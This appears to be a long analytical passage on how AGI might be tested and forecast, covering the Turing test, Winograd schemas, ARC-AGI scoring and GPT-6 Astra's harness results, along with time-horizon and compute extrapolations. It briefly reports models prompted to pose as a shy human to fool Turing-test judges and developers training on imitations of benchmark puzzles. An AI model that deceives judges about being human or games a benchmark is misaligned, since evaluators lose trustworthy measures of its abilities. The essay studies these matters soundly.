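If all four are true, passing a test doesn't prove that human-level AI has arrived. It may still be good evidence, depending on how strong the link in the third step is.

Passing a test would be strong evidence of general intelligence if its tasks were a random sample of everything people do, because testers could then estimate a system's overall failure rate. But nobody has a list of everything people do, so test designers choose tasks that are easy to write down and mark.

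Training for the test makes a pass even weaker evidence of general intelligence. Suppose a forecaster thinks a new system has a 10% chance of being at human level. A human-level system would pass a certain test 95% of the time, and a narrower system would pass 5% of the time. A pass then raises her estimate to 68%. If developers have trained for the test, so that a narrower system passes half the time, a pass raises her estimate only to 17%. She usually can't tell whether they have, because developers rarely publish what they trained on.

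### Three tests that machines have passed

In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect. Douglas Hofstadter predicted in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that a program that could beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. Deep Blue then beat Kasparov by examining about 200 million positions a second, and most people concluded that chess had never required general intelligence.

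A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." Changing "big" to "small" changes what "it" refers to, so grammar alone doesn't give the answer. In 2012 Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed a test made of such sentences, because they thought a machine would need common sense to pass it. At a competition in 2016 the best program got 58% right, not much better than guessing. In 2019 researchers at the Allen Institute for AI collected about 44,000 similar problems and trained a language model on them, and the model got 90% of the original set right. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), which Davis and Morgenstern helped write, accepted that machines had passed the test but treated common sense as still unsolved.

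Alan Turing proposed the Turing test in 1950 to replace the question of whether machines can think. For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, ran his three-way version. In each round, a judge exchanged text messages with a person and a machine for five minutes, then said which was the person. Judges picked GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time when it was instructed to act like a shy young person who used slang, and 36% of the time without that persona. They picked GPT-4o, also without a persona, 21% of the time, slightly less often than ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turns the user's statements into questions.

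A few lines of instructions doubled GPT-4.5's pass rate on the Turing test without making the model more intelligent. Jones and Bergen describe the test as a measure of how humanlike a machine seems, and IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* calls it defunct.

### The ARC puzzles

Developers could prepare chess programs and language models for those tests because the kinds of task were familiar. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, was meant to prevent this by making every puzzle new. It is based on Chollet's idea that intelligence is efficiency at learning. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to another grid.

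The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by brute-force search, and language models did badly for years. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that a preview of OpenAI's o3 later passed the nominal human baseline using very large amounts of computation. The publicly released version scored lower, at 53% on its medium setting.

In March 2025 Chollet's group released ARC-AGI-2, with similar puzzles that take people about 300 seconds each instead of 30. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) compared 82 approaches across the versions and found that scores were two to three times lower on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1, whatever the approach. The second set is harder for people too, so some of the drop was to be expected.

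Developers also found a way to prepare for puzzles they hadn't seen. A model can write millions of similar puzzles, check its own solutions and train on the successful ones, until hardly any hidden puzzle is unlike one it has practised on. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) believes this has happened, by accident or on purpose. The foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests, had given Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think grids of plain numbers without mentioning ARC. In its reasoning, the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, which are the colours ARC uses. This shows the model had seen ARC material in training, but not how much that helped its score.

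### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games that the foundation calls environments. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours, can use at most five keys and an undo button, and can click on a cell. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The games are turn-based, so reflexes don't matter, and they avoid letters, numbers and recognisable objects such as keys. Each game has several levels, starting with an easy one, and in later levels the player has to combine what they have learned.

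The foundation published 25 of the games as a demonstration and keeps 110 hidden, half for testing commercial models and half for its own competition. The hidden games are harder and use mostly different mechanics, so practice on the public games should help less.

To set the human baseline, the foundation tested 486 members of the public in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them finished every level, even if the other eight failed. This is all the foundation means when it says that humans can solve 100% of the games. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it, or the higher of the two middle numbers if an even number of people did. The baseline therefore describes a typical successful player, who is better than a typical tester.

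A system's score depends on how its actions compare with that baseline. If $h_l$ is the baseline for level $l$ and $a_l$ is the number of actions the system took, *ARC-AGI-3* gives the level score as

$$S_l = \min\left(1.15, \frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2$$

Levels that the system doesn't finish score zero. For a game with $n$ levels, of which the system finishes the first $k$, the game score is

$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\; \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right)$$

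so level 5 counts five times as much as level 1. The first term stops a system from making up for unfinished levels by being very fast on the others. The total score is the average over all games.

Suppose a system plays a five-level game with these invented results:

| Level | Human baseline | System's actions | Level score | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 25 | 64% | 1.28 |
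| 3 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 0.75 |
| 4 | 40 | 50 | 64% | 2.56 |
| 5 | 50 | not finished | 0% | 0 |

The weighted scores add up to 5.59 out of 15, or 37%. The cap for finishing four levels is 10/15, or 67%, so it doesn't lower the score.

The printed formula allows up to $1.15^2 = 132\%$ for a level, but the foundation's text gives the maximum as 115%. *VISTA* (2026), which used the official scoring program, gives the formula as $\min(1.15, (h/a)^2)$, which agrees with the text. The difference affects scores only when a system beats the baseline.

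Squaring the ratio penalizes exploration heavily. A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets only 25% of the credit (*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, 2026). Thinking is not penalized, because only moves in the game count as actions. At release, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

On 3 September 2026 ARC Prize published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which reports the new model's results on the 55 hidden games used to test commercial models. The foundation ran Astra in two harnesses and at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

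| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard harness | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |

The harnesses differ in what the model retains between moves. In the Standard harness, Astra keeps only the notes it writes for itself. In the Provider Adapter, it also keeps its hidden reasoning, and the software condenses the conversation when it gets too long instead of dropping the earlier parts. A person working under the Standard harness's limits would forget the thinking behind each move except for what they had written down.

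A score of 62.7% could mean that Astra finished every level with about 26% more actions than the baseline, or that it matched the baseline on some levels and failed others. ARC Prize reports that Astra took fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels. Beating the baseline on 96% of all levels would give a score above 90%, so that figure must come from the Provider Adapter or cover only the levels Astra finished.

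TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds that Astra still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none. Memory therefore mattered more than the reasoning setting. TNW also criticises a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because Sol had used the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness, which is still a very large improvement.

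The Provider Adapter score deserves more weight than TNW's headline suggests. In March the foundation refused to use harnesses for its official results, after finding that some worked only on the games their designers had seen. With a harness from Duke University, for example, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. But the Provider Adapter contains no advice about the games, it uses features that OpenAI offers to any developer, and the 55 games were hidden. The 99.9% is therefore the better measure of what Astra can do, though the 62.7% is more useful for comparing models from different companies.

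But Astra's best run cost about $340 per game, around 20 times as much as a human tester. The testers earned roughly $15 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they solved.

### Why ARC Prize doesn't call it AGI

In March the foundation said a system would beat ARC-AGI-3 if it matched human efficiency, on average, across hidden games it had not seen before. Astra did this in the Provider Adapter, about six months after the test came out. Chollet had expected it to take about a year, depending on how much developers targeted the test.

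ARC Prize calls the result "meaningful progress towards generalization" but says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI. According to TNW, its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, and its 55 short games test a small part of that. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, while much of what people do is open-ended.

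Researchers also disagree about what the games measure. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that scores depend mainly on perception (how well a system turns a grid of numbers into objects) rather than planning. The foundation had concluded that perception wasn't the obstacle, since Opus 4.6 could nearly master one game with the right strategy. But one game is weak evidence, and a harness that lets a model process the grid with code may help it perceive as well as plan. If perception does matter most, part of the gain since March may come from reading grids better rather than learning faster.

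The foundation says its tests measure the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI, and that this gap by definition keeps changing. When a system passes one version, the foundation builds another around tasks that people can still do and machines can't. On this view, AGI arrives when nobody can come up with a new test that ordinary people pass and the best systems fail, so no single test can establish it.

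Building tests around the gaps in models' abilities is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but forecasters can't use it as a threshold. No value has been fixed beforehand, and when designers stop finding gaps, nobody can know whether any remain. Some tests built this way will also always show a gap. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* describes 544 elementary questions that check whether models give the right answer every time, and invites the public to send in everyday questions that today's models get wrong. Those questions are useful for improving models, but a collection of known failures doesn't measure how often models fail.

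### Whether AGI has arrived

At Astra's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed people to "the AGI era" and said he personally thought "we're there". Bauschard's *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (2026) interprets this as a historical claim that people may look back on Astra as the start of a period, not as a report that Astra had passed a test for AGI. Three days after the launch, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted "AGI has arrived." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition or a test.

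There is a good case for their view. People who doubted that language models were intelligent designed ARC-AGI-3 as a demanding test of whether a system can learn rather than rely on memorised skill. The games were unfamiliar and came with no explanation, yet Astra learned most levels in fewer moves than a typical successful player. ARC Prize also found that it wrote down each game's rules in a compact private shorthand and used them to plan, which looks more like understanding than recall. The same model can write software, use a computer and do advanced mathematics. Most people in 2015 would probably have called such a system AGI, and sceptics who always find another missing ability can deny indefinitely that AGI exists.

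Astra improved eightfold on ARC-AGI-3, but its gains elsewhere were much smaller. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of everyday computer use, up from 65.7% for Sol. According to TNW, the testing company Artificial Analysis at first gave Astra 61 on its broad index of tests, the same as the model it replaced and five points behind Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis released a harder version of the index the next day, and in a further revision on 7 September Astra and Fable 5.1 tied for first place. Even then, Astra was not ahead of its best rival on this wider set of tasks, as we would expect if a system can do well on ARC-AGI-3 without general intelligence.

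Huang's view also doesn't seem to depend on Astra. In March, when every model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported that he had already said AGI was here.

The psychologist Gary Marcus replied that Huang's September post had "no evidence and no definitions". The business professor Ethan Mollick takes a position in between. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published in One Useful Thing that November, he defines AGI as being as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He judges Anthropic's newest models to be "almost" there, but says they still fall well behind people on parts of many tasks. His definition leaves out the physical world, dealing with other people, and most whole jobs.

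The dispute has since moved from general intelligence to superintelligence. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) reports that Musk declared on 22 November that superintelligence had arrived, after an Anthropic researcher announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude. Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher, answered that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions. Both can be right about the facts, because a system that helps prove a famous theorem might still be unable to drive.

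### Moving the goalposts

In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, Forrester criticizes Marcus for setting a harder standard after each success. Marcus helped write the ten-domain battery by Hendrycks and colleagues. According to Forrester, Marcus now relies instead on ten requirements taken from a bet, and several of them look more like requirements for superintelligence.

Revising a threshold is reasonable when the target stays the same and the critic can name something people ordinarily do that a system that passed the test can't. Deep Blue, for example, could play chess but couldn't read a newspaper. The revision is unfair if the critic changes the target or demands abilities that most people lack. It also helps if the critic says what result would be enough next time.

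By this standard Marcus is partly guilty. At the end of 2024 he made a bet of this kind with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, and its ten tasks included writing Pulitzer-calibre books and making Nobel-calibre discoveries. Hardly anyone can do those, so they are too demanding as a threshold for human-level AI. But if this is the bet Forrester means, Marcus named the tasks before the battery existed and long before Astra did. He also hasn't abandoned a test that Astra is known to have passed, because nobody seems to have published Astra's score on the battery. One of the bet's tasks was to learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours, and Astra's results suggest that AI is close to doing so.

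ARC Prize has a better defence, because it said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI. But its other statements encouraged a stronger reading. According to Semafor, the foundation said the test would warn when true AGI arrived. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, written while models were still failing, said the games make the same demands on an agent as real-world tasks. After Astra passed, the foundation stressed how little the games resemble the real world. These statements don't quite contradict each other, but a reader of the earlier ones would have expected a pass to mean more than the foundation now says it does.

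*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes every ARC test as "easy for humans, hard for AI", so a failure shows something that people can do and AI can't. ARC Prize now says it is exploring how to test open-ended innovation and whether AI can improve itself, but most people couldn't pass a test of either. If the foundation drops the requirement that ordinary people can pass its tests, the next version will no longer measure how far AI is from human level.

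### Hidden tasks and several tests at once

Keeping tasks hidden stops a developer from training on the answers, but the developer can still train on millions of imitations, as happened with ARC-AGI-1 and 2. Fresh tasks of a different kind are a better safeguard. A tester could wait until a developer has finished training a model, then commission new games from people who have never seen the old ones. If the model scored much lower on the new games, and people found them as hard as the old ones, that would show the model had been trained for the old format. This is expensive, since the ARC Prize Foundation needed its own game studio and hundreds of paid testers for the old games.

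Using several unlike tests together makes a narrow pass less likely. The forecasting site Metaculus does this in its question about the first "weakly general" AI, which requires a single system to meet four criteria:

- It reliably passes a text-only Turing test like the one for the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a former yearly contest.
- It gets at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas.
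- It reaches the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admissions test, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten past exams in its training data.
- It explores all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) relays a February post in which Mollick counted the first three requirements as met, the Turing test by GPT-4.5, the Winograd schemas by GPT-3 and the SAT by GPT-4, leaving only the game. But those are three different systems, and the question requires a single system that can do all four tasks. GPT-3 also scored just under 90% on the original Winograd schemas, and well below that on the harder set that Metaculus gives as an example. Newer models could very likely do better, but nobody outside the companies can check how many past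 exams a model was trained on.

*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that the Turing test is the hardest of the four because it is the only one where judges actively try to expose the machine. Jones and Bergen's judges, however, had five minutes and mostly made small talk, so determined experts might have caught GPT-4.5.

The remaining criterion is to find all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play, or about 22 million frames. An OpenAI program found them all in 2018, but it needed well over a billion frames. Nobody seems to have published a qualifying attempt with a current model. A model that learns new games as quickly as Astra might succeed, particularly since its training data probably includes descriptions of this one. Metaculus still listed the question as open in July 2026, with a median date of August 2028. Some of the remaining delay may reflect a lack of interest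 in running the experiment.

### Who decides

Even when the criteria are fixed in advance, someone must still decide whether a system has met them. Metaculus's stricter question about the first "general" AI adds a longer Turing test and the task of assembling a model car from instructions. A copy of its rules on the prediction site Manifold lists three ways to settle it: a demonstration, a credible statement by the developer, or a majority vote of the question's author and two experts. Relying on the developer's statement looks risky now that company executives announce AGI without naming a test, though the rules require the statement to address these specific criteria. A tiny play-money market on Manifold, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, gave a 76% chance that whatever system settles the question won't seem general enough to count.

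OpenAI's original agreement with Microsoft excluded AGI from the technology Microsoft could use and let OpenAI's board decide when AGI had been reached. In December 2024, The Information reported that the companies had privately agreed to define AGI as a system capable of generating at least $100 billion in profits. An accountant could check that, but a very good advertising system might meet the definition without having general intelligence.

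In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, and that OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel did so. Microsoft also secured rights to OpenAI's models through 2032, including models built after AGI. Both companies had strong reasons to define AGI precisely, but in April 2026 they amended the agreement again so that the payments run until 2030 regardless of technological progress, rather than until the panel verifies AGI.

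Outside adjudication would work better if people agreed on what the adjudicator should examine. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, June 2026) proposes a framework for this. The framework scores a definition on five criteria for how well it could serve as a public standard, then audits who wrote the definition, who profits from a particular verdict, who certifies the result, whether outsiders can verify it, and who may change the definition later.

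Aguilera Briones demonstrated the framework by judging one claim under six approaches, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim was that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks.

| What the approach counts | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Supported |
| Level on a scale of capabilities | Not supported |
| Profile on psychological tests | Not supported |
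| Efficiency at learning new skills | Not supported |
| Replacement of human labour | Undecided, for lack of evidence |
| Nothing, because the term is too vague | No verdict given |

Aguilera Briones concludes that these approaches measure different things, so more evidence about what AI can do won't necessarily make them agree. That seems right, but some of the verdicts can still change. The verdict on learning efficiency relied on ARC scores from 2025, when the winning contest entry solved 24% of the hidden puzzles. That verdict would be much harder to defend with Astra's results.

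The framework has had little testing. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, scored them and ran the demonstration alone, and acknowledges that others need to apply it independently. The audit is still useful because it reveals conflicts of interest that a comparison of scores would miss. OpenAI profits if people believe Astra is AGI, and NVIDIA profits from selling the chips such systems need. ARC Prize doesn't sell models, but it wrote its own definition of AGI, built the test, ran it and decides when to replace it. An outside body could at least run the test and decide when to replace it.

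## Can a capability metric be forecast without compute?

A test that everyone accepted would show when human-level AI had arrived, but to predict the date, forecasters also need to know how fast AI is approaching the test's threshold. The simplest method is to plot past results against time and extend the line until it reaches the threshold. This requires no estimate of how much computation a mind needs. But it assumes that whatever drove the past trend will continue, and growth in compute drove a large part of that trend.

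### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Forecasters first need a trend long enough to extrapolate. According to Epoch AI, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so no single benchmark covers the full history of language model progress. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), introduced in October 2025, therefore combines results from 41 benchmarks into one score per model.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They assume that each model has a capability $C$, that each benchmark has a difficulty $D$, and that

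$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha (C - D)}}$$

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Each benchmark has its own slope $\alpha$, which sets how quickly scores rise as models improve. A fitting program finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 2, and one model scores 88% on the easier and 12% on the harder. Its capability must be one unit above the easier benchmark's difficulty and one unit below the harder one's, so the benchmarks are two units apart in difficulty. If an old model scored 50% on the easier benchmark and a new one scored 50% on the harder, the new model must be two units more capable, even though the two were never tested on the same benchmark.

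The program isn't given dates or compute, so it can't build a steady trend into the results. Even so, the best models improved fairly steadily, by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The ECI rescales these units so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared in September 2024. Epoch AI finds that the leading score has risen in a straight line since then, by 14 points a year. Claude Fable 5 reached 162.5 in June 2026.

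In another analysis, Epoch AI puts growth at about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. The best model in April 2024 scored 127.6. At 8 points a year, a forecaster would have expected Fable 5's score in about August 2028, more than two years too late. Nobody could have made exactly this forecast, because the index didn't exist yet, but it shows how far off a straight-line forecast can be when the pace changes.

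Forecasters may also be slow to recognise a change in pace. Ho and colleagues tested a detection method on simulated data, and it usually detected a doubling of pace within two or three months. But when the pace hadn't changed, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average. On the real data it found a 1.95-fold acceleration in 2024, just below their detection threshold of a twofold increase.

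The ECI has no obvious threshold for human-level AI either. Epoch AI calls an ECI value on its own "an abstract number", though Epoch can convert it into expected benchmark scores. Adding people to the scale doesn't solve the problem, because a single number can't represent both their pattern of scores and that of many models. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract visual puzzles and little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse. Forecasters who want a threshold therefore usually turn to the time horizon, which is at least measured in hours.

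### From sixteen hours to a working year

One possible threshold is a 50% time horizon of a working year, or 2,000 hours. Ngo thought that a system able to do year-long tasks could do basically everything. METR's last usable measurement was of Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. The number of doublings still needed is

$$\log_2 \frac{2000}{16} \approx 7$$

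The wait depends on how long each doubling takes. In January, METR estimated 89 days for models since 2024 and 196 days for the whole series since 2019. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, put it at four months in the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

| Doubling time | Wait for one working year | Wait for three working years | Wait for one working year if effective compute grows half as fast |
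|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 20 months | 25 months | 41 months |
| 4 months | 28 months | 34 months | 56 months |
| 196 days | 45 months | 55 months | 90 months |

Counting from April 2026, the horizon would reach a working year in December 2027, August 2028 or around the start of 2030. Tripling the requirement adds only about 1.6 doublings. The last column assumes that the horizon doubles whenever effective compute grows by a fixed factor. If growth in effective compute slowed from tenfold a year to about 3.2-fold, half the rate on a logarithmic scale, each doubling would take twice as long.

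The table depends on several other assumptions:

- The horizon starts at exactly 16 hours. Since this is a lower bound, the true wait could be shorter.
- The doubling time stays constant for seven more doublings.
- A 50% success rate is enough. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was only 3.1 hours, which is 9.3 doublings short of a working year, so at that standard the wait would be 27 to 60 months.
- A 2,000-hour horizon means something. METR's longest task takes a person 30 hours, so nobody could currently confirm that a system had reached the threshold.
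- Year-long software tasks are a good proxy for everything else people do. The Remote Labor Index gives reason to doubt this.
- In the last column, the slowdown begins at once and lasts until the horizon reaches the threshold.

Ho and colleagues get a similar date from their capability scale. They found that a model's score predicts METR's horizon fairly well, with

$$\text{horizon in minutes} = e^{3.69\,C - 4.58}$$

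The fit explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks. If the leading score keeps rising at 0.55 units a year, it will reach about 4.4 by October 2028, which the formula converts to a horizon of roughly 1,900 hours. Ho and colleagues report 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. Seventeen 40-hour weeks are 680 hours, but at their growth rate the gap between the two estimates is about half a year of progress. The agreement with the table is weak confirmation, because they fitted the formula to METR's own data.

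Such extrapolations can be far off even over a shorter period. In early 2025, METR's trend had a doubling time of about seven months, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of one hour. Extending that trend to April 2026 gives a horizon of just under four hours. METR measured 17.4 hours for Mythos Preview, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, so even the low end was more than twice the prediction.

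A forecaster therefore has to decide whether the faster pace since 2024 will last, and can't tell from the trend line alone. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Kokotajlo says he thinks developers sped up progress by rapidly increasing the compute they spent on reinforcement learning. Once reinforcement learning accounts for most of the training compute, they can't keep increasing its share, so he expected the pace to fall back towards the long-run average. If he is right, a forecaster choosing between 89 and 196 days needs to know how developers are using their compute.

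### The compute inside the trend

Compute, algorithms and scores have all grown together for years, which makes it hard to tell how much compute and algorithms each contributed. Ho and colleagues separated them using Meta's Llama models. Within each Llama family, models of different sizes share the same training methods and data, so differences in capability should come from compute. They used the formula

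$$C = k \ln F + b$$

where $F$ is training FLOP, $k$ is how strongly capability responds to compute, and $b$ represents the quality of the algorithms. Three Llama families gave an average $k$ of 0.168. Among leading models, $b$ rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

This estimate is very rough. Using only the Llama 2 family gives a factor of 4, while Llama 3.1 gives 20, and the uncertainty range runs from 1 to 50. At the central values, better algorithms contribute about 0.3 of the 0.55 units gained each year, and more compute contributes the other 0.25. Halving the growth of compute would slow progress by about a quarter if algorithms kept improving at the same rate.

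Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, expect algorithms to slow down too. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which also need compute. Their model has two equations, in which each $g$ is a growth rate on a logarithmic scale:

$$g_{\text{horizon}} = \gamma\,(g_{\text{training}} + g_{\text{algorithms}})$$

$$g_{\text{algorithms}} = r \, g_{\text{experiments}}$$

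Here $\gamma$ is the percentage by which the horizon grows when effective compute grows by 1%. The paper estimates $\gamma$ at about 0.45. The constant $r$ measures how much algorithmic progress speeds up when experiments run faster, after allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. The paper cites an estimate of about 0.95 for OpenAI.

If training compute and experiment compute both grow at a logarithmic rate $g$, the horizon grows at $0.45 \times (1 + 0.95)\,g \approx 0.88\,g$. If compute grows fourfold a year, the horizon doubles about every seven months, which matches METR's trend from 2019 to 2025. If compute grows twofold a year, the horizon doubles about every 14 months.

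Halving compute growth slows progress by a quarter if algorithms improve regardless, and by half if they depend entirely on experiments. When Whitfill and colleagues included the contribution of researchers' labour, the slowdown was still about 45%. Their result depends on the assumption that AI won't speed up its own software research enough to make up for scarce compute.

Their evidence comes from two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, which they acknowledge is not much. On logarithmic scales, the horizon rose with training compute in a nearly straight line across about four orders of magnitude, but levelled off somewhat for the largest models. Part of this levelling off may come from how Meta trained Llama, because the line became straighter when the researchers corrected for differences in how efficiently compute was used to train each model.

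### If compute growth slows

Whitfill and colleagues applied their model to OpenAI's projection of its compute spending, which The Information reported in 2025. The projected compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028, then more slowly. Under this projection, the 50% horizon reaches one month in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continues. The 80% horizon reaches one month seven years later than the trend implies, because more of the growth it needs falls in the slow period. If the levelling-off at large sizes is real, the delays are longer, with the delay for a one-week horizon at 50%, for example, growing from two years to seven.

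These dates assume the seven-month doubling time, which was already out of date by spring 2026. At four months per doubling, the horizon would reach a 167-hour working month in about May 2027, before OpenAI's projected slowdown begins. A forecast that short can probably leave compute out. At 196 days per doubling, the horizon would reach a working year in 2030, so that forecast depends heavily on what happens to compute after 2028.

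People who prefer to extrapolate capability can fairly reply that compute forecasts have failed too. Cotra's dates were too late mainly because she underestimated algorithmic progress, and a perfect forecast of physical compute would not have corrected that. A capability trend includes the effect of better algorithms, even if nobody can identify them.

This is a strong argument for measuring capability but a much weaker one for ignoring compute. Past scores reflect growth in compute as well as better algorithms. Someone who extends their trend for ten years is therefore also forecasting ten years of compute growth, without checking whether anyone can build the chips and power stations. Extrapolating the capability trend also underestimated recent progress, as Cotra's model did.

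### Joining the two methods

The AI Futures Project tries to use both kinds of evidence. It thinks benchmark trends now show how much effective compute human-level AI needs better than comparisons with the brain do. It uses those trends to estimate the requirement, then projects when developers will meet it. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In outline, the model works like this:

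1. Estimate how METR's 80% horizon rises with effective compute, and guess the horizon an Automated Coder would need. Together these give the effective compute required.
2. Project effective compute from the growth of training compute and the progress of software research. That progress depends on human researchers, AI labour and compute for experiments, and it becomes harder over time.
3. As AI automates more coding, let it speed up the research in the previous step.
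4. Repeat the calculation many times with different values for the uncertain quantities, to get a range of dates.

Later stages model when AI can also choose research directions as well as the best human researchers, and how fast progress would be after that. They extend to an AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is a more demanding standard than human-level AI. An Automated Coder is a narrower target because it might be unable to do most other jobs.

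In April 2026 the group moved its forecasts for the Automated Coder earlier. Kokotajlo's median went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had estimated that horizons were doubling every 5.5 months, and Kokotajlo shortened this to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder needed from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

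A rough calculation suggests that the faster pace mattered more than the new requirement. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of 70 minutes, about 12.3 doublings short of three working years. Those doublings would take 68 months at 5.5 months each, or 49 months at 4 months each. Lowering the requirement to one working year saves another 6 months. The calculation leaves out the model's feedback from automation, but Lifland's forecast moved about as far as Kokotajlo's without a reported change in the requirement.

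Still, Kokotajlo used his judgement to change the threshold after seeing a result. He kept the same definition of an Automated Coder but revised the horizon he thought corresponded to it. In December he had been unsure whether a one-month horizon would be enough or whether 100 years would be needed. Those two values are about ten doublings apart, or about three and a half years at four months per doubling.

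### Objections to the curve

The choice of curve can matter more than the choice of threshold. The AI Futures Project expects each doubling of the horizon to be easier than the last, because AI should eventually outperform people on tasks of any length. Suppose the first of seven doublings takes four months. If each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, all seven take 21 months, and the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. If each takes 10% more, the seven take 38 months. The data so far can't clearly distinguish these cases.

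METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) objects that this one assumption can move the model's date for an Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. It argues that the time horizon is too poorly defined to settle the matter and that more direct measures would narrow the range. One such measure is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers.

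In a later update, the AI Futures Project agreed that relying on horizons has "huge weaknesses", and that perhaps no finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. It added two other ways of setting the requirement, coding uplift and the revenue of the leading AI company. In a simple version of the uplift method, Kokotajlo assumes that AI currently makes engineers twice as productive, that the gain above 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to a factor of 20. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

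$$5 \times \log_2 19 \approx 21 \text{ months}$$

The result depends heavily on the starting value. A METR study found that AI made engineers only 1.04 to 1.2 times as productive, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's employees estimated their own speed-up at four times on average. The result is 33 months with a starting value of 1.2, but 13 months with a starting value of 4. Uplift is easier to interpret than a horizon, but until someone measures it better, it doesn't give a much narrower range of dates.

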